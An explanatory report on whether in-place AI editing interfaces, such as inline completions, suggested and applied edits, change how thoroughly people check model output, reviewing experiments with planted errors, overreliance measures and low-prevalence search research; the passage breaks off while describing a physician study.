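# Do in-place AI editing interfaces make people check model output less?

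## What in-place editing is and how scrutiny is measured

In-place AI editing means using a language model (a program that writes text or code on request) whose output appears inside the user's own document, message or code file. The main alternative is a separate chat window, from which the user copies whatever is useful into the document. Many products offer both, but office software has been moving towards in-place editing. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* describes an assistant that creates and edits text in place. An entry in Microsoft's published product plan, *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (Microsoft 365 Roadmap, 2026), lists direct editing as the default behaviour of the Copilot chat in Word. *TreeWriter* (2026), by researchers who build writing tools, calls these interfaces inline editors.

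Language models make mistakes, so someone has to check their output before it is used. Scrutiny here means that checking, whether by reading, reasoning, testing or looking things up. It is hard to tell whether where the output appears changes how well people check it, because tools that put output in different places usually differ in other ways too, such as how much text arrives at once and what happens to text the user leaves alone.

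### One wrong sentence, five interfaces

Suppose a travel agency clerk is writing to a customer about a city trip, and the model adds a sentence recommending a museum that closed years ago. In *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), office workers customised emails for a fictional travel agency, most of them with help from GPT-4. The paper describes errors such as a recommendation to visit a zoo that shut in 2017.

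In a **separate chat**, the clerk pastes in the email and gets back a complete revised version that includes the museum. The clerk's own document doesn't change unless the clerk copies text into it. A clerk who copies selectively can leave the museum out by not copying it. But 17% of the 64 professionals that Laban and colleagues surveyed said they copy the model's whole version, which would bring in the museum with nothing to mark it as new.

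An **inline completion** is text or code that the tool proposes at the cursor. The clerk types "While you are in town" and the rest of the sentence appears in pale grey. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an editor of this type, in which the writer requests each suggestion with a button (many commercial tools offer them unasked). Pressing Tab accepts the grey text up to the next punctuation mark, and typing on ignores it. The suggestion becomes part of the email only if the clerk accepts it. Accepted text turns black and looks the same as the clerk's own prose, and the clerk has to delete or retype it to correct it.

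A **suggested edit** is a marked change to existing text. InkSync, the editor that Laban and colleagues built, shows deleted words struck out in red and new words in green, with a small menu to accept or dismiss the change. If the clerk does nothing, the museum remains a proposal. Accepting or dismissing it takes one click, but to reword the sentence, the clerk must accept the change first and then type. An "Accept All" button covers edits that came from the chat panel, so the clerk can accept the museum without noticing it in a batch of harmless improvements. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes measuring this imbalance with the amplification ratio, which is the information in the system's output divided by the information in the user's input. A click on "Accept" carries very little information, so the ratio is high.

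With a **ready-made draft**, the whole email is already in the editor, and the clerk can revise it or send it. Nothing is sent until the clerk presses "Send", but the museum stays in the email unless the clerk finds it and deletes it. Deleting text is easy on a laptop but less so on a phone. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study in India of doctors revising model-written answers to patients' questions, one doctor complained that deleting a long passage on a phone meant holding down the back key for a long time.

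An **applied edit** is a change that the model makes directly to the file. When the clerk asks for a more personal email, the email changes, and the sentence about the museum stays unless the clerk undoes the change, restores an earlier version or deletes the sentence by hand. Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Edit Your Word Documents Directly on iPhone* describes Copilot working this way, except in shared documents, where it first displays a preview that the user must confirm. Applied edits can also be marked. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Word's Copilot just got much smarter at handling complex edits*, Copilot's changes in Word are visible by default, and Copilot can switch on Track Changes, Word's running record of edits.

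The same red and green display can show either suggested or applied edits, depending on what happens to a change that nobody reads. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, highlights what an AI agent has changed and puts "Keep" and "Undo" controls beside each change. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that the changes are not saved until the user accepts them, which makes them suggested edits. But VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists an option, off by default, that accepts pending edits automatically after a delay. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, pending edits in a file are also kept when a programmer stages it, which means preparing its changes to be recorded in the project's history.

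### Noticing, reading, judging, fixing

To catch the museum error, the clerk has to notice that the sentence is new, read it, judge that it is wrong, and fix it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight of AI systems into similar steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly, and have both the ability and a practical way to intervene. They treat these as preconditions, so the failure of any one is enough to let an error through.

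An interface can help with one of these steps and hurt another. Coloured marks help the author notice changes, whereas a chat that returns a full rewrite makes this harder because, as Laban and colleagues point out, the author must compare two drafts mentally. But InkSync's marks disappear as soon as the author accepts an edit, so a clerk who accepts quickly, meaning to reread later, comes back to an email in which the museum no longer stands out. Laban and colleagues therefore added a separate audit view that highlights accepted text again. For applied edits, noticing depends on whether the tool's list of changes is complete, and the VS Code list omits whatever an agent changes through terminal commands or scripts.

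People seem to read AI output more carefully in small portions. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised essays in Word with AI feedback, which appeared either in a chat panel or as comments attached to particular passages. When the task was grammar and style, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. One student described looking over the chat's revised essay and pasting it in whole, but said the comments came a little at a time and required some thought about each change. These results are suggestive, but the word counts only measure how much text students pasted. The study had no planted errors (faults researchers deliberately put into the output), so it doesn't show whether the students with comments caught more.

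Inline completions show most clearly that noticing a suggestion is different from judging it. The text appears at the cursor, so the writer can hardly miss it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that such completions capture attention and interrupt the writer's own ideas, and that writers tend to accept the ready text as a kind of default. Inline placement therefore increases noticing but may well reduce judging. The paper advises designers to move suggestions that could shift a text's topic or stance to a sidebar, where writers can consider them deliberately. Wherever the suggestion appears, the clerk still needs memory or a search to know that the museum has closed.

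Correcting a draft can introduce new errors. The doctors in *Editing with AI* edited the draft directly and also instructed the model to change it. Direct editing left informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes in nine answers, from six doctors. The instructed versions had none of these, because the model rephrased each edit when inserting it.

### Counting what gets through

Suppose the model makes ten suggestions for the email, four of which are wrong, and the clerk accepts three of the wrong ones and five of the right ones.

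| Suggestions | Shown | Accepted | Rejected or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Right | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Three measures follow directly:

- Acceptance rate = accepted suggestions ÷ suggestions shown = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%.
- Miss rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.
- Overcorrection rate = right suggestions rejected or changed ÷ right suggestions shown = 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%.

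The clerk let through three of the four errors, although an acceptance rate of 80% may look like careful checking. Of the eight suggestions the clerk accepted, 37.5% were wrong, compared with 40% if the clerk had accepted all ten unread.

The acceptance rate cannot reveal this because it mixes two groups. If *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *M* the miss rate and *O* the overcorrection rate, then

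acceptance rate = *w* × *M* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *O*),

which here is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.8. One known number on the left leaves three unknowns on the right. Even with *w* fixed at 0.4, the clerk could have reached eight acceptances by taking two, three or four of the wrong suggestions, for a miss rate of 50%, 75% or 100%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, an acceptance rate of 80% would fit a miss rate of zero just as well as one of 100%. Companies that publish acceptance figures for their tools rarely know *w*, which limits what those figures can say about checking.

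The miss rate needs to be read alongside the overcorrection rate, because someone who rejects every suggestion without reading it has a miss rate of zero. Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, combines the two in a single number for how well a person tells right from wrong: *d′* = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means accepting right and wrong suggestions equally often. The clerk in the earlier example scores about 0.3, and would score about 1.6 by accepting the same five right suggestions but only one of the four errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this approach for people who receive AI advice after making a first decision of their own. It calls the share of wrong advice accepted the "false alarm rate", which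 is the miss rate in this report.

A comparison across all five interfaces should count the errors left in the finished document, because a ready-made draft has no "Accept" button and a user may accept a suggestion and correct it a minute later. Laban and colleagues use roughly this method, reporting the percentage of inaccurate edits that participants dismissed and kept out of the final email. The miss rate is the remaining percentage.

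Two further terms describe behaviour that the table cannot fully capture. **Overreliance** means accepting wrong output when the user could have caught the fault. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a feeling. The clerk's three misses count as overreliance only if the clerk could have discovered the errors. A minute's search would probably have shown that the museum was closed, but missing an error that no available source could reveal would not be overreliance. **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. A miss alone doesn't establish automation bias, because the clerk must also have discounted contrary evidence, for example by seeing a closure notice and passing over it.

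Researchers measure over-reliance in different ways, so their percentages are not always comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 20 of them, people decided first, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. The first decision lets researchers distinguish people the AI misled from people who were already wrong. One formula in the review counts over-reliance only when the advice led people to change a correct first decision to an incorrect one, and divides that count by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In-place editing seldom supplies a first decision, because the AI's text is on the page before the person has formed an opinion. Asking for a decision beforehand would change the interface being studied.

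Text is rarely just right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may keep the direction of a passage but reject one claim in it, which accept-or-reject measures handle badly. They suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the model's version and recording when users check the output, such as by clicking on sources. For persuasive, fluent output, they recommend controlled studies with planted errors, which give at least some sentences a known right answer.

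### A decisive test

The cleanest experiment would use the same model, task and planted errors for everyone, and randomly assign only where the output appears. Researchers would probably have to fix the output in advance, because a live model responds to what each person types, which can make the content differ between groups. This happened in the AnchoredAI study, where the chat gave replies averaging about 300 words and the other interface produced about 14 short comments per task.

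A separate chat and a ready-made draft are the easiest pair to match, because both can deliver an identical email, one in a conversation window and the other in the editor. Suggested edits and applied edits can also contain the same sentences if the researchers divide the text in the same way. Inline completions are harder to match because they continue what the writer has just typed, so a test would need scripted completions at fixed points in the email.

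The experiment needs planted errors, but on their own they don't isolate the effect of the interface. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) distinguishes between randomising whether the AI's advice is better or worse than the person's own answer and randomising the default suggestion about whether to follow it. Moving text from a chat into a document changes the default, so the experimenter has to keep the quality of the output fixed while varying the placement. The number of errors also matters, because if half the suggestions are wrong, people may grow suspicious and check more than they would at work.

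Such a test would also have to be fairly large. Each group needs roughly 150 planted errors to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 75% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. With four errors per person, that is about 38 people per group, but the test would need more because a careless person tends to miss several errors.

*Beyond the Chat* covers both parts of this design, but in separate experiments. The first compared chat-only replies with in-document edits, without any planted errors. The second included planted errors, but every participant received in-document edits.

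## Why editing in place might weaken or strengthen checking

No one has yet run such a test, but research on aviation, baggage screening and decision aids suggests several ways in-place editing could make people check less, and some ways it could make them check more. Most of these depend on conditions that tend to come with in-place editing, such as the user being busy writing when the text arrives, rather than on the placement itself.

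### Why people might check less

People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to watch it less closely when manual tasks compete for their attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call this complacency in their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that it affects experts as well as novices.

A clerk who uses inline completions is in a similar position. The grey text about the museum appears while the clerk is still deciding what to tell the customer, so the clerk has to divide attention between judging it and composing the next sentence. A clerk who asks a separate chat for a draft has stopped writing and can give the reply full attention. Complacency should therefore cause the most misses with inline completions, and more when the clerk is in a hurry. It is less of a concern with a ready-made draft, which is also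 in place but arrives before the clerk starts writing.

Automation bias is closely related, and Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems partly to attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that it causes in aviation and monitoring tasks. People act on wrong advice, as the clerk does by accepting the closed museum, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. If the clerk typed the wrong arrival date and the model didn't change it, coloured marks elsewhere in the email may draw the clerk's attention away from the error. The size of the bias also depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so figures from cockpit studies are a poor guide to email editing.

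Defaults could matter as much as attention. With ready-made drafts and applied edits, the model's text stays in unless someone changes it, so a clerk who tends to leave things alone would let more errors through but would also overcorrect fewer good sentences. If so, suggested edits should do about as well as a separate chat, even though they appear in the document, because in both cases the model's text stays out until the clerk accepts it or copies it in. Inline completions are a borderline case because *Reactive Writers* found that people tend to accept them.

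Fluent prose may also mislead. Readers often take a well-made sentence as a sign that its writer knows the subject. This is a rough but usable guide with human writers, since someone who hasn't looked up a museum tends to write about it vaguely. A language model, though, writes as smoothly about a closed museum as about an open one. Its prose is equally fluent in a chat window, so fluency alone doesn't favour either arrangement. But the chat window reminds the clerk that a machine wrote the sentence, and that reminder disappears once the sentence is in the email, in the same type as everything else.

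Some evidence suggests that reminding people that a model wrote the text makes them check it more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024) of 28 developers, who were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code on their own. When the researchers told them that a model had generated the code, they searched and verified more and repaired it better, but their mental workload increased. The code fragments were short, and a label on a whole file might lose its effect with use. Still, the result suggests that people would miss fewer errors if an editor continued to mark the model's text after they accepted it.

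Text in an editor also feels provisional. The clerk may accept the museum sentence, intending to reread the email before sending it, and then never do so. If people generally behave this way, the ease of fixing mistakes later makes them careless now. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a relevant experiment, though it used pictures. Twenty young adults searched arrays of objects for a tool, such as a hammer, and pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Half could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

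When tools were rare, the people without that key missed 31% of them. The people with the key missed 27% on their first answers, a difference small enough to be chance, and their corrections brought the figure down to 10%. The experiment gives no support to the idea that an undo button makes people careless, although with ten people in each group it could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

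Fleck and Mitroff's study doesn't show that people catch mistakes by rereading. Participants made their corrections within moments, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that they had noticed the tools but answered too fast. A clerk who never knew that the museum had closed would not notice the mistake in the same way. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies also found that the chance to correct helped only marginally when the search was hard. If people do rely on fixing things later, they should accept many errors at first, and the test is how many remain in the finished document.

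### Faults that seldom occur

Fleck and Mitroff were studying the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of search targets when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported it in 2005, using images somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. According to Fleck and Mitroff, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Detection keeps falling as targets become rarer still, and *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) calls it catastrophically low for the rarest.

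The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. They also cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, though Fleck and Mitroff had earlier cited a radiology study that found no significant effect. Researchers disagree about the cause. People may stop searching sooner, or want stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the effect to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people.

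These percentages shouldn't be applied to documents, because looking for a hammer among toys and vegetables is quite different from judging whether a museum is open. But if the general pattern holds for text, each remaining error will be harder to catch as models improve. Experiments that plant errors in a third or half of the output would therefore understate how often people miss errors in everyday work.

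In-place tools often split a model's output into more pieces, so a smaller share of the pieces contain an error even though the model's error rate is the same. One false claim makes a 300-word chat reply faulty, but if the same words arrive as 14 suggested edits, only one edit is wrong. A user who has just clicked "Accept" several times in a row may accept that edit too before taking in what it says. The low-prevalence effect therefore predicts more misses when a tool divides the same text into more suggestions.

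### Why people might check more

There is also a good case that smaller edits are easier to check. Someone judging one changed sentence can hold all of it in mind, with the surrounding email in view. The clerk can see, for example, that the model's pick-up time contradicts the arrival time two lines above. Coloured marks also spare the clerk from comparing a full rewrite with the original by eye. But small edits can hide inconsistencies between them, such as two changes that each read well but give the customer different meeting places.

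*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest experimental support. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, while others got the same route in words beside it ("left, left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

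In medium and hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was shown on the maze. Written directions did no better than a suggestion with no route. In a small follow-up with hard mazes, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

This comes close to comparing output in place with output alongside, although it also replaces words with a picture. It shows that putting information where users need it can help them miss far fewer mistakes. However, the maze contained everything participants needed to catch the mistake. Similarly, a user can catch an arrival time that contradicts the booking if the booking is in the email, but can't discover that the museum is closed just by reading the sentence.

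In-place editing can also make errors easier to fix. In a separate chat, the clerk who spots the museum error may have to ask for another version and paste it in, whereas in the editor the clerk can just delete the sentence. This could matter because in an experiment with 2,784 people, cited by Bengio and colleagues, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Not every in-place tool reduces that effort, as the doctors who revised answers on their phones found.

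### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an explanation that can fit much of both cases. They argue that overreliance is largely a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. For example, people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss. Earlier researchers had often explained overreliance as a bias built into human thinking.

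They set out the account in words, but it can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who doesn't check can expect to lose *p* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still loses *L* when the check fails, for an expected total of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

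*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

This assumes that fixing an error takes no effort once the user has found it. If a repair takes effort *r*, then *L* − *r* replaces *L*, so a check is worth more where corrections are easy.

The maze experiments broadly support the rule. When participants got only a suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, because checking took more work. The drawn route made a clear difference compared with a suggested exit alone only in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most effort. In another experiment, the researchers paid 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and those offered the higher bonus accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

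Most of the mechanisms above affect a term in the rule. Divided attention increases the effort of checking, and coloured marks reduce it. Seeing the surrounding text can raise *d*. Fluent prose and a familiar typeface lower the user's perceived *p*, and the thought that they can always fix the text later lowers their perceived *L*, but the true values of *p* and *L* don't change.

This example uses invented numbers to show how placement can and can't help with checking. Suppose the model adds one sentence to the clerk's email. The sentence has a 5% chance of containing a slip the clerk could see from the email itself, such as a date that contradicts the booking, and a 5% chance of making a false claim about the world, such as saying that a closed museum is open. Either mistake would lead to 30 minutes of apologies and rebooking for the agency. Careful reading finds 80% of the visible slips,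 and a web search finds 90% of the false claims. Finding and reading the new sentence takes 90 seconds in a separate chat but 20 seconds with marks in the document. The search takes two minutes either way.

| Check | Value (*p* × *d* × *L*) | Cost in a separate chat | Cost with marked edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the new sentence | 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,800 = 72 seconds | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Search to see if its claim is true | 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,800 = 81 seconds | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |

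A clerk who follows the rule reads the sentence only if it appears as a marked change in the document, and doesn't run the search either way. Moving the text into the document therefore lets the clerk catch most of the wrong dates, but the clerk still misses all of the closed museums because finding them requires the search.

The advantage also depends on how much time a mistake would waste. With these numbers, reading is worthwhile in the document when that time exceeds about 8 minutes, and in the chat when it exceeds about 38. The clerk would therefore read in the document but not in the chat only when the time falls between those limits. Above about 44 minutes, the search is also worthwhile, wherever the sentence appears.

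For users to catch the museum error at lower stakes, the tool would have to make the search itself faster. A link to the museum's opening hours beside the sentence might cut the search from 120 seconds to 15, well below the 81 seconds it is worth. For code review, Jarmak similarly recommends attaching to each claim something that could prove it wrong, such as a test. Jarmak also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations of AI advice help only insofar as they let people verify that advice.

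The rule's weak point is that people don't always choose how closely they look. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that targets would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically, but those who couldn't correct their answers still missed almost a third of the targets. If minds wander during dull work, as Dewis and colleagues argue, *d* falls even for someone who has decided to check. Stakes help only up to a point, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect but that rarity had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

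### Checking less because the model is better

The rule also implies that people should check less as models improve. Suppose a newer model makes visible slips in 1% of sentences, down from 5%. Reading the marked sentence is now worth about 14 seconds and still takes 20, so the clerk is better off not reading it. The clerk used to catch 4 of the 5 slips in every 100 sentences and now misses the only one. The miss rate has risen from 20% to 100%, but customers still receive 1 slip per 100 sentences and the clerk saves the reading time.

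Each of those misses counts as overreliance, because the clerk could have caught it. The decision to check less was still sound if the clerk's estimate of the error rate was about right. Checking less is justified when *p* has really fallen, but not when the error rate is unchanged and the text only looks more finished or more like the clerk's own.

A good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Jarmak makes this point about AI agents that run software, where hundreds of clean restarts of a service don't show whether the agent can safely change the service's passwords. Likewise, a clerk who has accepted 200 good grammar edits has learned almost nothing about how much the model knows about museums. In-place tools may encourage people to extend their trust from grammar to facts, because they can present a comma and a factual claim in the same colours with the same button.

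Checking less can look better than it is for two other reasons. First, someone else may bear the loss. If a customer wastes an afternoon at a locked door and never complains, the clerk's own *L* is close to zero, so skipping the check makes sense for the clerk but not for the customer. Second, skill can fade with disuse. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Someone who seldom checks may eventually have a lower *d* when checking matters.

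### Where the accounts disagree

An experiment could separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the default. Two groups would see the same edits with the same red and green marks, but changes left untouched would be rejected in one group and accepted in the other. If the marks mostly determine how many errors remain, both groups should leave about the same number. If the default matters more, the group whose untouched changes are accepted should leave more errors.

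Another useful comparison would show people the same rewrite either whole or in 14 pieces. The pieces should be easier to read, which predicts fewer missed errors, but the low-prevalence effect predicts more. Both effects could apply, in which case the pieces should help while errors are common and lose their advantage as errors become rare.

Miss rates alone won't distinguish people who stop reading from people who read but lean towards accepting. Suppose a user who reads everything misses 20% of errors and overcorrects 10% of good suggestions, which gives a *d′* (sensitivity) of about 2.1. If in-place editing leads that user to accept half the suggestions unread, misses rise to 60%, overcorrection falls to 5% and *d′* drops to about 1.4. If it only makes the user more willing to accept suggestions, and overcorrection again falls to 5%, misses rise to about 32% and *d′* does not change.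 Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rare targets in visual search typically reduce both hits and false alarms, so rare errors should likewise increase misses and reduce overcorrection.

The cost-benefit account gives the most specific prediction about the effect of placement. Users should miss fewer faults visible on the page with marked edits than with a separate chat, but placement should make little difference to faults they can find only by looking something up. Raising the stakes should reduce misses of both kinds. If higher stakes make no difference, wandering attention becomes the more likely explanation.

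## Experiments with wrong facts in documents and message drafts

People accept most of the false statements that researchers plant in a model's output. Office workers accepted about three-quarters of the false suggestions in one study, and physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts in another. But everyone in both studies received the model's text inside the editor, so the results don't show whether people would have caught more errors using a separate chat. Only one experiment comes close to comparing the editor with a separate chat and counting the factual errors left at the end, and major errors appeared equally often in both.

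### A separate chat against edits in the document

That experiment is the first of two studies of the InkSync editor by Laban and colleagues. Fifty-five people took part, but an OpenAI outage disrupted three sessions, so the researchers analysed the other 52. Each person customised three emails for the fictional travel agency and had about five minutes for each. One email might go to a retired customer with limited mobility who was considering Singapore. The writer had to make the tone professional and suggest things the customer could do there.

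Each person used three of six interfaces, which the researchers assigned in random order. The six were manual editing, a separate chat with GPT-4, an in-document chat that also placed suggested edits in the email, an automatic checker for typos and tone, a tool for requesting changes to a selected passage, and a combination of all the in-document tools.

Afterwards, GPT-4 listed possible factual errors in each finished email. The researchers reviewed the list by hand and rated each confirmed error as major or minor. For example, they rated an invitation to swim at Iguazu Falls, where swimming is banned, as major and a recommendation of snails to a family with young children as minor. The last column of the table shows the number of major errors divided by the total number of personalised recommendations in the emails.

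| Interface | Emails | Recommendations per email | Major errors | Minor errors | Major errors per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | 34 | 2.9 | 3 (9%) | 9 (26%) | 3.0 |
| Typo and tone checker | 32 | 1.5 | 1 (3%) | 7 (22%) | 2.1 |
| Separate chat | 29 | 4.3 | 5 (17%) | 6 (21%) | 4.0 |
| Changes to a selected passage | 32 | 5.1 | 5 (16%) | 8 (25%) | 3.1 |
| In-document chat | 30 | 5.5 | 5 (17%) | 15 (50%) | 3.0 |
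| All tools combined | 35 | 4.9 | 3 (9%) | 8 (23%) | 1.7 |

The separate chat and the in-document chat each left five major errors in about 30 emails. With so few emails, the true rates could still differ by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

Minor errors were more common with the in-document chat, at 15 against 6. If this were the only comparison, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, but six interfaces allow 15 pairwise comparisons, which makes a chance gap more likely. The combined interface included the same in-document chat and had a minor error rate of only 23%. Five of the nine extra errors were cases of overselling, a category that includes pushy sales language as well as false claims. The gap is so far only weak evidence that people check facts less carefully when edits appear in the document.

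The experiment also made the separate chat harder to use than usual. To discourage participants from bringing in text from outside tools, the researchers blocked pastes of more than 50 characters, which is shorter than many sentences. Participants using the separate chat couldn't paste the chatbot's whole version, as some office workers do. They had to retype a long recommendation or paste it in fragments, and it is hard to retype a sentence without reading it. The study therefore compared clicking "Accept" with something close to copying out by hand. Participants might have let more errors through if they had been able to paste normally from the chat.

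Laban and colleagues instead point out that major errors appeared in 14.8% of emails from the four interfaces where people could ask the model for content, compared with 6% from manual editing and the typo checker. But the emails written with those four interfaces also contained more than twice as many recommendations, each of which could be wrong. The error rate per 100 recommendations was about 2.9 with those interfaces and 2.7 with the other two. The model seems to have added errors mainly by adding facts.

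These figures have other weaknesses. The researchers reviewed only the errors GPT-4 had listed, and GPT-4 may be poor at spotting false claims it wrote itself. The percentages may count an email twice if it contained two errors. The table covers 192 emails, but 52 people writing three each would have produced 156, and it isn't clear where the other 36 came from. Most importantly, the study didn't count how many false statements the model offered in each interface, so its measure of errors left in the emails can't be converted into a miss rate.

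### Newer comparisons

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the two placements using planted errors. The closest is the AnchoredAI study by Lou and colleagues, which compared chat feedback with comments attached to the text. When students worked on grammar and style, they changed 7% of the essay with attached comments and 23% with chat. When they worked on argument and structure, they changed similar amounts with both.

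Lou and colleagues think the chat caused changes to spread to sentences that didn't need any. That would create more chances for errors, but the study didn't check whether the extra changes were wrong. Unlike most in-place tools, the comments gave students advice about a passage, and students often had to write the change themselves.

The students' ratings of their own effort are harder to interpret. They spent about the same time on the task with either interface, but rated the mental demand at 81 out of 100 with comments and 52 with the chat. Lou and colleagues think the extra effort was useful because it made students think about each change. That is probably true of some of it, since several students described it that way. But ratings of physical demand also rose, from about 26 to 51, which suggests that some of the effort went into working through a long list of comments. Under the cost-benefit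 rule, that kind of effort would discourage checking.

*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) also compared a chat panel with notes attached to the text, but its 29 participants were reading documents, so they had no writing of their own to keep free of errors.

### False suggestions and a "Verify" button

The second study by Laban and colleagues counted the false statements that people saw. Thirty-five people customised emails about trips to places such as Madagascar and Jordan, chosen because American office workers would know little about them. The researchers gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to include subtle factual errors in every other chat reply, so about half of its suggestions were false. People could identify the false suggestions with a web search, but often not by reading alone.

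Without help, participants saw an average of 3.0 false suggestions per email and accepted 2.3 of them. They rejected 23.4%, but they may have recognised even fewer as false, because people can also dismiss a suggestion for its style or because the email is already long enough.

For another email, InkSync added a warning beside any edit that introduced new information, whether true or false. A "Verify" button next to the warning produced a list of search queries that participants could click to open in Google. With these aids, participants kept out 43.5% of the false suggestions and accepted 1.7 per email, so the miss rate fell to about 57%.

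In their introduction, Laban and colleagues describe this as a 44% reduction in the number of inaccurate edits accepted, but a fall from 2.3 to 1.7 is a 26% reduction. The miss rate also fell by 26% in relative terms. The 44% appears to be the 43.5% of false suggestions that participants kept out with help, which includes those they would have kept out anyway. The share kept out did nearly double.

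Some of the improvement may also be due to practice. The paper lists the email without warnings first and doesn't mention varying the order, although the earlier study randomised it. If all participants worked in the listed order, they had already seen several false suggestions before the warnings appeared and may have become suspicious. In the closing survey, they agreed only weakly that the system's information was accurate.

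It is also unclear whether the warnings helped people tell true from false or just made them more reluctant to accept anything new. The paper doesn't report an overcorrection rate, the share of true suggestions that participants dismissed. If they accepted 90% of true suggestions without warnings and about 76% with them, for example, their ability to tell true from false (*d′*) would be the same in both tasks, and reluctance would explain the whole change.

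Participants started about two verifications per email, and a verification took 44 seconds on average across the study. That is roughly a minute and a half of checking per email for 0.6 fewer false statements, or about two and a half minutes for each extra one kept out. At that rate, checking would save plenty of time for the travel clerk in the earlier example, who loses 30 minutes to each mistake. But half of the suggestions in this study were false. If only one in 20 were, the same amount of checking would take about 25 minutes per error kept out and save the clerk only about five minutes per error.

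In a final task, participants used InkSync's audit view on an email from one of the earlier tasks. They had five minutes to mark each piece of the model's text as verified, incorrect or unsure. For emails that writers had edited with the warnings on, editing and auditing together stopped or detected 73% of the false suggestions. If the audited emails were typical, the auditors found about half of the errors the writers had let through.

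In an audit, unlike in ordinary editing, the person isn't trying to compose anything, the model's text stands out again, and the instructions are to check every piece of it. The study can't show which of these differences helped most. The audit only flagged errors, so someone still had to correct them.

Even with all this help, people missed about a quarter of the false suggestions. A simpler safeguard is to ask people to confirm each change, but many participants in the *TreeWriter* study were asked to do this and said they still often accepted changes without inspecting them closely. Other designs force people to examine the model's plan before its draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this approach with planted errors.

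### Physicians and ready-made drafts

InkSync's participants were writing about countries they didn't know, whereas Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested people with relevant expertise. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. They could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation.

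Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faulty drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

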